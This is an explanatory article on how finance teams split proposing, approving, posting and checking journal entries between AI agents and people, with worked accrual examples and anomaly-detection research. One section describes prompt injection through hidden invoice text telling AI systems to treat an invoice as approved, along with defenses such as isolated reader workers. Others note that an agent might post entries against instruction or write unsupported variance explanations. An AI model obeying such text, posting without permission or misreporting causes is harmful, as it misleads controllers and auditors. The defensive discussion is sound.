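# Division of authority between AI systems and people in accounting and audit evidence

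## How an entry reaches the ledger and who decides at each step

In accounting, dividing authority between AI systems and people means deciding who may propose a change to a company's books, who may approve it, who may record it and who checks it afterwards. People and fixed computer programs used to do all of this work. Companies now also give some of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as ledger queries. An agent can collect the documents behind a cost, draft the entry and send both to an accountant for approval.

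Such agents are now ordinary commercial products. Fulmore (2026), in *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, notes that software firm FloQast launched its agents in March 2025 and that competitor BlackLine made its own generally available in July 2026. He also cites a March 2026 KPMG survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders, in which active use of AI in finance was 75 percent, up from 30 percent in 2024. Only 42 percent of the leaders called their organisations fully "assurance ready". Fulmore concludes that finance teams are deploying the tools faster than they are documenting them.

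### One accrual in debits and credits

A company's general ledger is the record of all its accounts and the source of its financial statements. Each account has a running balance for one kind of item, such as cash, repair costs or money owed to suppliers. A journal entry changes those balances through equal debits and credits. A debit raises an expense or an asset and lowers a liability; a credit does the reverse. An entry is a draft and changes no balance until it is posted, or added to the ledger.

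Costs belong to the period in which the work was done, but invoices often come later. An accrual records a cost or income in its own period, before the invoice or the cash arrives. The University of Cambridge's *Expenditure accruals* (2025), a procedure for the university's finance staff, gives a simple example. An engineer repairs a machine in mid-July and will charge £1,500, but the invoice will not come until August, and the university's financial year ends at the end of July. The entries are shown below, with a last line for payment based on the University of Colorado's *FYE Accrual Example*.

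| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Accrual | Repairs expense £1,500 | Accrued liabilities £1,500 |
| 1 August | Reversal | Accrued liabilities £1,500 | Repairs expense £1,500 |
| 20 August | Invoice | Repairs expense £1,500 | Accounts payable £1,500 |
| On payment | Payment | Accounts payable £1,500 | Cash £1,500 |

The £1,500 counts as a July expense. In August the reversal and the invoice cancel out, leaving no expense for the repair in the new financial year. Without the reversal, the university would count the repair twice. If the invoice still has not arrived by the end of August, staff repeat the accrual and reverse it in September.

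If an estimate is wrong, the error falls in the next period. Suppose the engineer bills £1,800. The reversal takes £1,500 out of August's costs and the invoice adds £1,800, so £300 of July's cost is recorded in the wrong financial year.

### The close, and why accruals need judgement

At the end of each month or year, accountants bring the ledger up to date and prepare the financial statements, a routine called the close. In the accounting cycle that the textbook publisher OpenStax describes, they first record transactions and post them to the ledger. They then list every account's balance in a trial balance, make adjusting entries, list the balances again and prepare the statements. Accruals are among the adjusting entries, so accountants make them late in the process, when time is short and some documents do not exist yet.

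The £1,500 repair needed little judgement, because the engineer's price was known. *It's Accrual World*, a University of Colorado staff training deck, includes a poll question about a harder case. A partner institution on a research award bills the university monthly. The fiscal year ends on 30 June, but the June invoice should arrive in late July. Staff may accrue an estimate from the partner, accrue the average monthly expense, wait for the invoice before deciding, or do nothing because the sum is immaterial. An accountant could defend any of these options in some circumstances, and the choice can change the amount recorded for June.

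The uncertainty in accruals is usually modest. *Definitions*, from Australia's accounting standard-setter, the AASB, says it is generally much less than in provisions, which are liabilities of uncertain timing or amount. Still, an accrual whose amount nobody can measure exactly is an accounting estimate, and rests on a method, data and assumptions. Under *AS 2501*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, a decision not to recognise an item can also be an estimate. PCAOB staff warn in *Audit Focus* that estimates are open to management bias, and that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

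### Why manual entries carry more risk

Many accruals involve no such choice. According to Indiana University's *Overview of Accrual Accounting*, the university's purchasing system automatically posts the accrual for goods that a department has received but not yet paid for. The system picks the accounts by a fixed rule and copies the amount from the order. A manual journal entry is one that a person or an agent composes, rather than one that a system generates from a routine transaction. By that definition, an AI agent's draft is a manual entry even though nobody typed it, because the agent chose the accounts, the amount and the period.

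The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in audits, makes a slightly different distinction, between standard and nonstandard entries. Standard entries, which record monthly sales or recurring estimates, generally pass through the company's internal controls. Nonstandard entries, such as a one-off write-down of an asset, might not be subject to the same level of control. A monthly accrual that someone types in by hand is therefore manual but standard, and entries that are both manual and nonstandard raise the most concern. Managers can also override controls that otherwise seem to work, for instance by telling a subordinate to record an entry.

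The PCAOB lists features that inappropriate journal entries often share: seldom-used accounts, a preparer who does not normally make entries, a period-end date with little explanation, and round numbers. A late accrual made in good faith can have several of these features, so it is difficult to tell inappropriate entries from untidy ones. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus Points a Lens on Journal Entries* (2025) reports that the board's staff continue to find a large number of deficiencies in how auditors examine journal entries.

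### Four steps of a decision

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not own the results. They split a decision into four steps, and a journal entry passes through the same ones:

- Initiation is the making of proposals. For an entry, an accountant or an agent drafts it.
- Ratification is the choice of which proposals to carry out. Here someone approves the entry or rejects it.
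- Implementation is the carrying out of what has won approval, which for an entry means posting.
- Monitoring is the measurement of how the decision-makers performed, together with the rewards that follow. Checking posted entries is the accounting part of it.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They claim that where decision-makers do not bear a major share of the financial effects of their decisions, organisations assign management and control to different people. A manager who both proposed and approved decisions could act against the owners' interests. For example, a division head whose bonus depends on July's profit would lose nothing by leaving out the £1,500 repair, and might receive a larger bonus.

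The accountant on site knows that the engineer came, and passing such detail up the hierarchy takes time and effort. Fama and Jensen therefore expect large organisations to leave proposals and execution with the people who hold the knowledge and to give approval and monitoring to others. They make an exception for small firms where one or a few people hold most of the relevant information. Those people can both manage and control decisions, provided they also own the firm and bear the losses from their own mistakes.

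An AI system owns nothing and pays for nothing, so the exception cannot cover it. But the theory is about self-interest, and an AI draft can be wrong even when nobody stands to gain from the error. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which publishes a widely used framework for internal control, commissioned guidance on this problem. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems give probabilistic outputs and can be "confidently wrong", and advises companies to treat each output as a claim that needs validation. The risk of error is a second reason for a separate approver. The approver needs independence to guard against self-interest, and also needs to know enough about the repair, the supplier and the account to notice a wrong number.

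A company can't withhold a bonus from an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is Fulmore's advice to track the agent's error rates and exceptions every period and to set in advance the threshold at which the company removes it from the workflow.

### The rules around the entry

Segregation of duties is the rule that no one party may prepare, approve and record the same transaction. Fama and Jensen cite it as an example of their own principle, noting that auditors recommend that whoever is responsible for billing should have no role in receiving or recording customers' payments. When companies use AI, Emett and colleagues want them to also separate the ability to configure the system from the authority to approve or review its outputs, since a person who can loosen the settings can let entries through without approving them. Companies can enforce these separations through access rights in the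 ledger software.

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of checks a company uses to keep material misstatements out of its financial statements. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing those checks, requires the auditor to evaluate the procedures by which a company initiates, authorises, records and processes journal entries. These steps are close to the ones Fama and Jensen list. The most serious deficiency is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A company can have a material weakness even when its statements contain no material misstatement, so a missing approval step is still a deficiency when the entries are correct. Even good controls give only reasonable assurance, because people can make mistakes, collude or override the controls.

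Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of someone reading the accounts. It applies to errors combined as well as individually. Suppose a company's materiality is £500,000. One missing £1,500 accrual is far below that. If an AI system makes the same mistake for 400 suppliers, the total is £600,000, which is material even though each error would look trivial to the person reviewing it. People also judge materiality within parts of an organisation. At the University of Colorado, for example, each department decides whether a travel-card charge is material enough to accrue manually.

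Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, it includes both information that supports management and information that contradicts it. There must be enough evidence, and it must be relevant and reliable; more of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside alone, and an original document is generally more reliable than a copy. An approver usually decides on an evidence pack, which holds the proposed amount with its calculation, source documents, assumptions and contrary evidence. The company produced much of the information in that pack, so the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, before using it.

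The company's accountants prepare, approve and post entries, and management is responsible for the controls over those entries. Internal auditors, who also work for the company, test whether its controls operate. The external auditor comes from an independent firm and gives an opinion on the financial statements and, in the audits that *AS 2201* covers, on internal control. External auditors may use internal auditors' work. Under PCAOB standards, they can use more of it when the internal auditors are more competent and objective, and less when the control carries more risk. The external auditor's procedures do not count as part of the company's control, so a company that lets an AI system post entries cannot rely on the annual audit to check them.

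### Three ways to divide the steps

Under the most cautious arrangement, the AI system only drafts. Emett and colleagues suggest separating AI assistance from the authoritative decision in areas of significant impact, and Fulmore wants an AI agent's accrual estimate to get the same review as an analyst's.

A company can also let the system post entries by itself within limits on amount or confidence. In one example in the COSO guidance, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an item only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff sample the postings afterwards. People still ratify the entries, but as a class and in advance, and they never see most of them. It is harder to judge whether this is good enough for accruals, where the amount is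 often an estimate, than for bank matches.

In the loosest arrangement, the system posts entries first and people review them later. Emett and colleagues describe an accounting team whose AI process accrued expenses automatically from past invoice patterns. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and did not post the monthly accrual. Approval before posting would not have caught this error, because there was no entry to approve. The team found the gap at month end through variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones. The close took longer, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close.

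The table shows which steps an AI system may hold under each arrangement.

| Step | Drafting only | Drafting, with posting below a limit | Posting with later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing (initiation) | AI system | AI system | AI system |
| Approving (ratification) | A person, for every entry | A person, for every entry above the limit; below it, people approve only the limit itself | AI system, in effect: no person decides before posting |
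| Posting (implementation) | A person, or the ledger software once a person has approved | AI system below the limit; above it, as in drafting only | AI system |
| Checking (monitoring) | A person; an AI system may flag entries | A person, who also samples what the AI system posted; an AI system may flag entries | A person, after posting; an AI system may flag entries |

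## How an AI system assembles the evidence for an accrual

At month end, an AI agent that proposes accruals has the same job as a junior accountant. It must identify costs that have not yet been invoiced, find documents that show their size, and subtract whatever the ledger already contains. In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published about a page of instructions for this job.

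The month-end closer, one of ten agent templates in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, runs the close checklist, prepares journal entries and produces close reports. A template combines skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, with connections to a company's data and extra AI models for sub-tasks. The skill for accruals is *Accrual schedule*, which has about 1,300 installs according to its directory page (skills.sh, 2026). Anthropic offers the templates as starting points, so a company's version may differ from the published one.

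### Listing the costs and finding the documents

The agent starts from the company's accrual policy list and produces one row for each item, such as the audit fee, bonuses or utilities. A cost that nobody put on the list gets no row, so the company also has to search for costs it did not expect. Smithery's *Journal Entry Preparation*, a skill for drafting entries, lists several places to look: open purchase orders with confirmed receipts, contracts with work done but not billed, recurring arrangements with suppliers, and expense reports submitted but not processed.

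Accounting software can do part of this search. In DualEntry's *How to Draft Accruals with Copilot and a Scheduled Agent*, an agent runs each month, lists the suppliers that usually have a bill by then but have none in the open period, and suggests an amount for each based on past bills. A person then sorts the list, because a missing bill needs an accrual only if it means a cost is unrecorded. The service may instead have ended, or the invoice may be waiting for approval in another part of the system.

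Among the documents behind a row, a contract or purchase order gives the agreed price, while a receipt or timesheet shows how much the company has received. If a company orders $50,000 of parts and $20,000 of them arrive by the closing date, it owes $20,000, and an agent that read only the order would accrue too much. If an invoice for June's work arrives on 4 July, while the June books are still open, the invoiced amount can replace the estimate.

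### Reading documents that outsiders wrote

Anthropic's accrual skill labels supporting invoices and vendor statements as untrusted. A separate AI model with its own tools reads them and extracts the amounts. The skill then applies company policy to those amounts.

Anthropic takes this precaution because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone could add a line to an invoice telling AI systems to treat it as approved, perhaps in white type that a person wouldn't notice. skills.sh's *GL ↔ subledger reconciliation*, a copy of another Anthropic skill, guards against this by requiring the agent to treat outside records as data and never follow instructions in them.

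A model may not always obey such a rule, so Anthropic also limits what the reading worker can do. *GL Reconciler* describes the design for a related agent, which compares the ledger with more detailed records and can pass its findings to the month-end closer. Only the reading worker opens outside documents. It can read and search files but has no connection to company systems, and it returns short pieces of data in a fixed format that a script checks. A command hidden in an invoice therefore reaches only a worker that can't carry it out. The main agent can query the ledger, and another worker checks each discrepancy against trusted sources before a final one writes the report.

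The reader can still return a wrong amount. If hidden text causes it to report $90,000 for a $9,000 invoice, the number passes the script's check because it has the right format. The separation protects the company's systems but does not verify the amount.

Ordinary misreading causes the same trouble without any attacker. COSO describes a procurement team whose tool misread unfamiliar wording in a vendor's new contract template as "no discount". A legal team's tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. COSO recommends giving every extracted field a confidence score, having a person review the fields with low scores, and having two reviewers check any new template before the tool uses it on live documents.

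### The accrual formula

Once it has the amounts, the agent calculates:

accrual = basis × (days in period ÷ days in basis period) − already booked

The basis is the full amount for some longer period, usually a year. Take an illustrative maintenance contract that costs $365,000 for the year from 1 January, or $1,000 a day. By 31 January the company has booked one invoice for $12,000. The row would look like this:

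| Field | Rule in the skill | Value at 31 January |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual name | From the policy list | Maintenance |
| Basis | Contractual or estimated full amount, with its source | $365,000 |
| Period portion | Basis × days in period ÷ days in basis period | $365,000 × 31 ÷ 365 = $31,000 |
| Already booked | Earlier accruals plus invoices posted | $12,000 |
| This-period accrual | Period portion − already booked | $19,000 |
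| Support reference | Document or ledger query behind the basis | Contract number |

By 28 February the supplier has provided 59 days of service, worth $59,000. The company has booked $31,000, made up of the $12,000 invoice and January's $19,000 accrual, which stays on the books in this example. The new accrual is $28,000, the cost of February's 28 days.

An agent could easily take "days in period" to mean the days in February alone. It would then calculate $28,000 of service, subtract the $31,000 booked since January, and get −$3,000. The draft entry would reduce the company's costs in a month when it received $28,000 of maintenance. The error comes from subtracting two months of bookings from one month of service. Service and bookings must cover the same dates. The agent can count both from 1 January, or it can count February's service and subtract only what the company has booked for February,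 which is nothing.

The skill defines "already booked" as accruals from prior periods plus invoices posted "this period". If the period is February, that leaves out January's $12,000 invoice. An agent that followed the definition literally but counted all 59 days of service would subtract only $19,000 and propose an accrual of $40,000. The definition works if "period" means the whole time since the contract began, and a company using the skill would do well to say so in its policy.

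Reversals can also cause errors in the calculation. Under the skill, some accruals reverse on the first day of the next period, as the University of Cambridge's £1,500 repair accrual did. If January's $19,000 accrual reverses on 1 February, only the $12,000 invoice remains on the books, and the accrual at 28 February should be $47,000. The reversal reduces February's cost by $19,000, so the net cost is still $28,000. But an agent that overlooks the reversal when adding up past accruals would propose an accrual of $28,000, and February's net cost would come out at $9,000.

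Anthropic's *Roll-forward* (2026), a companion skill, checks the accrued liabilities account. The opening balance, plus new accruals, minus reversals and payments, must equal the closing balance in the ledger. The agent cites a ledger query for each line and has to report any gap instead of filling it with a balancing figure. This would catch a missing or duplicated posting but not the overlooked reversal, because $19,000 plus $28,000 minus $19,000 is $28,000, the same balance the ledger would show. The company owes $47,000, which is $59,000 of service less $12,000 invoiced. To find the error, someone has to compare the closing balance with the contract.

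The day count also works only if a service costs the same every day. That is a reasonable assumption for rent or a maintenance contract but wrong for a one-off repair, so the skill lets a company set a different formula in its policy. Where no contract fixes the amount, the accrual may be based on an average of the last three months. An average of March, April and May will be too low for June if an office turns on its air conditioning that month.

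### Drafting the entry and stopping

For January, the agent drafts a debit of $19,000 to maintenance expense and a credit of $19,000 to accrued liabilities. It adds a memo with the accrual's name, the period and the supporting document. The skill ends with an instruction not to post the entry, so the agent leaves the draft for the controller, who is in charge of the company's accounting. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026) applies the same limit to all ten agents. None posts to a ledger, and a person signs off on every output.

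An agent that has a tool for posting entries may use it even when instructed not to. DualEntry's scheduled agents have no way to write to the ledger, so one that is told to book the accruals returns a report about them instead. But DualEntry also has a guide for connecting Claude to its ledger, and the tool in that guide posts a record immediately, with no draft stage or confirmation prompt. If a company gave that tool to an agent running the accrual skill, a one-line instruction would be the only thing preventing the agent from posting its draft.

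### When the documents disagree

An accrual for a half-finished project is harder to determine than one for the maintenance contract, which leaves little to decide once the arithmetic is right. In another illustrative case, a consulting firm is working for a fixed fee of $600,000 and has invoiced $210,000 by the closing date. Based on timesheets, the project appears to be 48 percent complete, but the project manager says 55 percent.

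| Source | Share complete | Value of work done | Already invoiced | Accrual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timesheets | 48% | $288,000 | $210,000 | $78,000 |
| Project manager | 55% | $330,000 | $210,000 | $120,000 |

The timesheets and the manager's estimate may differ even if both were prepared honestly. Suppose the consultants have logged 2,400 hours out of a budget of 5,000, which is 48 percent. If the manager now expects the whole job to take about 4,360 hours, the same 2,400 hours are 55 percent of it. The difference then comes entirely from how much work is expected to remain, and searching through old documents will not settle that. The figures may also differ because the last week's timesheets are late, or because the manager wants the project to look on schedule.

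The accrual skill has room for only one amount per row, but when two sources disagree, it is better for the agent to give the range and explain what causes it. If the agent entered the midpoint, $99,000, neither source would support that number, and the approver would never learn that the sources gave different amounts.

### What goes into the evidence pack

The skill outputs a table and a draft entry, and it requires a reference only for the basis. For the consulting project, that reference is the $600,000 contract, which nobody disputes, but the approver needs evidence about the part of the accrual that is in doubt.

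Other guidance covers the missing details. Smithery's list for every journal entry includes the calculation, the source documents, the period, the preparer and the reversal date. COSO adds the file and version of each source, the version of the AI model, the known limitations and any contrary information. Fulmore wants reviewers to be able to inspect a record of the steps the agent took and the exceptions it raised. DualEntry tells users to attach the calculation to the entry itself, because a memo that mentions an average does not prove that figure.

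A pack for the consulting project could contain the following:

| Part of the pack | Contents |
|---|---|
| Proposed amount | $78,000 to $120,000, with the calculation for each end |
| Source documents | Contract, invoices, timesheets and the manager's written estimate, each with its file and version |
| Ledger check | The query that found $210,000 of invoices, and any earlier accruals or reversals |
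| Assumptions | The fee is fixed; hours worked are a fair measure of progress; the total hours expected |
| Contrary evidence | The 7-point gap between the two estimates, and what might explain it |
| Gaps | Weeks with no timesheets; no statement from the consulting firm |
| Preparation record | Model version, date of the run, steps taken and exceptions raised |
| Draft entry | Accounts, period and reversal date, with the amount left for the approver |

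The controller should start with the contract. If the consulting firm charges by the hour, the percentages don't matter, and the accrual is the hours worked at the agreed rate less the amount invoiced. If the fee is fixed, the controller has to decide which measure of progress to rely on, or whether to ask for more evidence. A statement of unbilled work from the firm would help because it comes from outside the company, although the firm has an interest in a high figure.

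Suppose the controller asks about the gaps and learns that one week of timesheets was late. Those hours raise the timesheet estimate from 48 to 51 percent, so the work done is worth $306,000 and the accrual is $96,000. This is close to the midpoint, but the controller can now explain it to an auditor. The pack should also record why the controller did not accept the manager's 55 percent. When the project ends, the company can compare both estimates with the final hours to see whose method came closer.

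A company that is being sued may owe nothing, whereas it certainly owes the consultants something for the work they have done, and only the amount is in doubt. The accounting test for a legal claim is whether a loss is probable and whether the company can estimate it. Suppose a former supplier sues for $400,000 and the company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 30 percent. An agent could multiply the two and draft an accrual of $120,000, with the court papers attached. The draft would look as tidy as the consulting estimate, but a loss with a 30 percent chance is not probable, so the correct accrual is zero. An agent can usefully collect the claim, the lawyers' letters and the outcomes of similar cases, but management, with legal advice, has to decide whether the loss is probable before anyone applies a formula for the amount.

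### Missing documents

A missing document can make an accrual too high or too low. If nobody has posted the $12,000 maintenance invoice by 31 January, the agent will accrue the full $31,000. If the invoice then enters the January books, the company will show $43,000 of cost for $31,000 of service. If the contract is missing from the policy list, the agent will accrue nothing.

Some tools show when they lack the data for an estimate, so an accountant can see the gap and deal with it. Numeric, which sells software for closing the books, marks a supplier "estimate needed" when there is no billing history to average. DualEntry says that its assistant gives no amount when the data is missing.

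Failures are more dangerous when they leave no blank to alert the accountant. A scheduled DualEntry agent can access only the records its owner can, so if the owner has no access to a subsidiary, the agent cannot find missing accruals there. After three failed runs in a row, the schedule stops without notifying anyone. In either case, an accountant might assume that no accruals were missing.

Staff can check the agent's list against records it did not produce. They can go through last month's accruals, the active contracts and the open orders with receipts, and ask about every item that is not on the list. In the first weeks of the next month, they can also look through new invoices for work that suppliers did before the closing date. They should confirm that the agent ran and that it covered every company in the group.

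### A change in billing

In COSO's case "The Vanishing Accrual", a supplier moved to quarterly billing. COSO does not explain how the AI process turned past invoices into an accrual, but a simple average illustrates how such a process can go wrong.

Suppose a supplier invoices $10,000 every month until March, then switches to one $30,000 invoice after each quarter, starting in July. An agent that accrues the average of the previous three months' invoices correctly accrues $10,000 for April. In May the average includes April's zero and falls to $6,667. In June it includes two zeros and falls to $3,333. By 30 June the company owes $30,000 but has accrued only $20,000.

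Rules that look for missing bills can fail in a similar way. Numeric's software looks for suppliers with no bill in the open month but one in the month before. It also picks up suppliers with no bill in either month but bills in three of the five months before that. Going by invoices alone, these rules would list the supplier in April, May and June, and again in August, just after the July invoice, but miss it in September. A supplier that bills quarterly can't have three invoices in five months, so the second rule will never apply to it again.

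The accrual can also be too high. DualEntry's sample instruction uses the mean of a supplier's last three bills as the suggested accrual. Once all three are quarterly bills, the suggestion for a single month will be $30,000, three times the real cost. But the instruction also calls for the date of each bill, so an attentive reader could notice the three-month gaps.

The accounting team in the COSO case set variance thresholds that trigger an immediate investigation, in addition to its alerts and the controller's review. The thresholds need to apply to individual suppliers. If the expense account totals $500,000 a month, a missing $10,000 is 2 percent of it, and a 5 percent threshold for the whole account would not flag it. Where there is a contract, the company can avoid the problem by basing the accrual on it, because a price of $120,000 a year gives the same daily cost however often the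 supplier bills.

### False invoices

Separating the reader from the rest of the system stops it from following instructions in an invoice, but does not protect against a forged invoice. An agent that works correctly can still produce a false accrual with a proper citation. COSO lists synthetic records among the new fraud risks that generative AI brings, and tells companies to consider threats from inside as well as outside. For instance, the division head whose bonus depends on July's profit could change the invoice for the £1,500 repair to £500 instead of hiding it, which would add £1,000 to profit and leave an entry that looks complete.

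To catch a forged invoice, someone has to compare it with records the forger does not control, such as the purchase order, a warehouse receipt, or a note from the engineer's contact on site. For a large or unusual amount, staff can call the supplier on the number already in the company's files, since the number on a forged invoice may lead to the forger. An AI system can do much of the matching, but it may lack the information that all the documents came from the same manager. In that case, three documents that agree are little better evidence than one. COSO advises tagging each extracted item with its file and method of capture, which can help a reviewer see whether an invoice came directly from the supplier or through an employee.

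### Explanations without support

At the close, the agent also writes short explanations of why costs have changed. Anthropic's *variance-commentary*, another of its finance skills, requires a reason based on the underlying activity, not a restatement of the number. Its example answer attributes a $1.2 million rise in cloud spending to reserving extra graphics processors for a launch in May. If the data doesn't show a cause, the agent has to write that the driver is unclear and flag the line for the controller.

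This is a sensible rule, but it depends on the model detecting when it lacks evidence. Language models write fluent explanations with or without evidence, and a false one can be plausible. Most companies about to launch a product do spend more on computing, so a controller who knows about the launch may accept the explanation without asking whether anyone looked at the reservations.

COSO wants citations for every material output. A citation helps only if someone opens it. DualEntry similarly advises its users to trace figures to source records they have opened themselves and not to rely on a number in the assistant's reply. The reviewer should check that the record exists, that it supports the stated reason, and that the amounts match. If the ledger shows $500,000 of new reservations, the explanation is true, but the controller still has to find out where the other $700,000 of the $1.2 million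 came from.

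## How an AI system flags manual journal entries

An employee responsible for small-package delivery accounting at Macy's, the US department store chain, deliberately made false accrual entries and falsified the documents supporting them. Macy's postponed its quarterly results in late November 2024 to investigate, and Fortune (2024) reported that the hidden costs came to between $132 million and $154 million. The company's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice that US-listed companies file about important events, put the total at about $151 million, from the fourth quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2024.

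Macy's recorded about $4.36 billion of delivery costs over those three years, so the hidden part was about 3.5 percent. The company judged the errors immaterial in every past period, but it still reported a material weakness in its controls over manual journal entries for delivery and some other costs, and over the reconciliation of the related liabilities. The design of those controls did not allow for the possibility that an employee might get round them, and the checks on whether the supporting information was reliable were inadequate. The audit committee then withdrew management's report on the company's controls as of February 2024, and told investors not to rely on the opinion on them from its auditor, KPMG. Macy's said in its next annual report that it had fixed the weakness by 1 February 2025.

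The false entries did not affect payments to vendors. A company can pay its carriers in full and still report too little cost. Suppose deliveries cost $10 million every month and the invoice comes a month later. In April an accountant accrues only $8 million, which hides $2 million of cost. In May the reversal subtracts $8 million and the April invoice adds $10 million, so the missing $2 million appears in May's costs. A correct accrual of $10 million for May would raise that month's reported cost to $12 million, and somebody would probably ask why. To keep the $2 million hidden, the accountant has to accrue only $8 million for May as well. Hiding another $2 million would take an accrual of $6 million.

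This arithmetic makes it hard to stop. Fortune later reported that the Macy's employee had made one mistake, which led to years of cover-up.

The example also shows that such entries are hard to find because each is an ordinary monthly accrual, made to the usual account by the usual person. The best clue is outside the entry, in the difference between the $8 million the ledger shows as owed to the carriers and the $10 million on the next invoice.

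### Warning signs and rules

The table lists all the warning signs in *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's fraud standard. For each one, it gives a way for software to test for it and an example of a legitimate entry that would also match.

| Warning sign in *AS 2401* | A test in software | An honest entry that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, unusual or seldom-used account | Few postings to the account this year | The yearly insurance premium |
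| Made by someone who does not usually make entries | Few entries under that user name | A colleague covering for someone on holiday |
| Recorded at period end or after closing, with little or no explanation | Late date and a short description | A rushed accrual |
| Made before or during preparation of the statements, with no account number | Blank account field | An adjustment in a spreadsheet that someone has yet to code |
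| Round number, or the same ending number each time | Last digits of the amount | A fixed monthly fee |

A rule checks fields such as the date, user, account and amount, and lists the entries that match. Anyone can see why an entry is on the list. But a rule finds only what its author thought of, and a person who knows the threshold can stay under it. The Macy's employee normally prepared delivery accruals, so the first two tests would probably not have flagged those entries.

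AI drafting weakens some of these signs. If one agent drafts every accrual, all of them carry the same user name, so the second test has nothing to compare. An agent also writes a full description every time and calculates amounts to the cent. The company can recover some of the lost information by recording who started each run and who supplied the documents.

Rules also flag many honest entries. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026, in work dating from 2024) tested four rules in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, using an artificial ledger for a garden-tools company. The rules flagged the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten days or more after the document date, and entries made at night or at weekends. The ledger held 51,076 entries, of which the researchers had altered 573 to make them anomalous. The rules flagged all 573, along with 10,019 normal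 entries, so an auditor checking every flag would have had to read about a fifth of the ledger. The rules were certain to catch every anomaly because the researchers had planted them only among entries that the rules would select.

### Benford's law

In many large collections of amounts, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of amounts whose first digit is d:

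P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of amounts should begin with a 1, 17.6 percent with a 2, and only 4.6 percent with a 9. The pattern appears when amounts span a wide range, such as from tens to millions. An amount of $1,000 must double before its first digit changes, whereas $9,000 needs to grow only 11 percent. Debreceny and Gray, two accounting researchers, tested the digits of journal entries against the law in 2010.

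A Benford's law test counts the first digits of all the amounts in an account, or all those one person entered, and compares the counts with the expected ones. Suppose an employee can enter amounts below $5,000 without a second signature. Among 1,000 of that employee's entries, about 97 should begin with a 4. If 180 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a reviewer should look at the entries just under $5,000. The test can't show which of the 180, if any, are improper, and there may be an innocent reason for the excess, such as a supplier that charges $4,200 a month.

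Benford's law is little use for finding a few bad entries in a big ledger. Among 200,000 amounts, about 9,150 should begin with a 9, but that count typically varies by about 90 by chance. Twenty false entries would be too few to detect, even if every one of them began with a 9. The law also fails for amounts that prices or policy keep within a narrow range, such as many recurring accruals.

### Scoring entries by how unusual they are

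Few companies have enough confirmed examples of bad entries to train a model on. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) therefore says that methods that need no labelled examples are essential. These methods measure how far an entry differs from the rest of the ledger.

One approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Software first turns an entry into a row of numbers. Each account and each user has its own place in the row, with a 1 if it appears in the entry and a 0 if not. In the garden-tools study a row had 92 numbers, which the network squeezed down to 3 before expanding them to 92 again. With so little room, the network learns to rebuild common combinations well and rare ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original numbers, x, and the rebuilt ones,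 y:

error = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the network rebuilds the 1 for a common account as 0.95, that place adds 0.0025 to the sum. If it rebuilds the 1 for a rare account as 0.1, that place adds 0.81.

Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues introduced this method for journal entries in *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) and tested it on two real accounting datasets. Auditors and forensic accountants who looked at the results considered the flagged entries worth following up.

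The score ranks the entries, and somebody has to decide how many to flag. In the garden-tools study, Gronewald and colleagues flagged the top 1 percent, or 511 entries, of which 138 were planted anomalies. The data contained 573 planted anomalies, so even a perfect ranking would have left 62 of them unflagged.

The Isolation Forest, a different method, did much better on the same data. It repeatedly splits the ledger at random and scores each entry by how few splits it takes to separate it from the others. It found 554 of the 573 entries, with 5,546 false flags. Keeping only the entries that both the Isolation Forest and the rules had flagged reduced the false flags to 1,214. When the model instead received the rules' results as extra input, it found all 573 entries, with 1,881 false flags.

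### Unusual entries and wrong ones

Most unusual entries are legitimate. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) ran nine detectors on a larger artificial ledger with 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalous. For five of the nine, including the plain autoencoder, at least 96 of the first 100 entries flagged were legitimate ones on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities.

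The researchers also planted five types of anomaly in four real companies' ledgers. In the largest ledger, which had about 280,000 postings, three detectors each ranked 98 planted anomalies among their first 100 results. At least 95 of those 98 were postings to an account that nobody had used before, so an auditor who stopped after 100 would have tested almost only one kind of risk. A detector that compares each posting with its nearest neighbours found only 34 anomalies, but they were of more than one type.

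All nine did badly on postings where the new account was on the other side of the entry. In the first 100 postings, none found more than 15 percent of these in any ledger. The cause was the data preparation, which gave every main account its own column but gave an opposite account one only if it was among the twenty most frequent. Two models with the same design can therefore miss different entries, and a company that buys one should ask how it encodes each field.

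Other anomalies can't be seen in a single row. The artificial ledger contained 20 payments that a fictional employee had matched to unrelated transactions. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked the highest of these 4,641st. When Gronewald and colleagues compared each payment with the item it was supposed to settle, all 20 ranked in the top 1,000.

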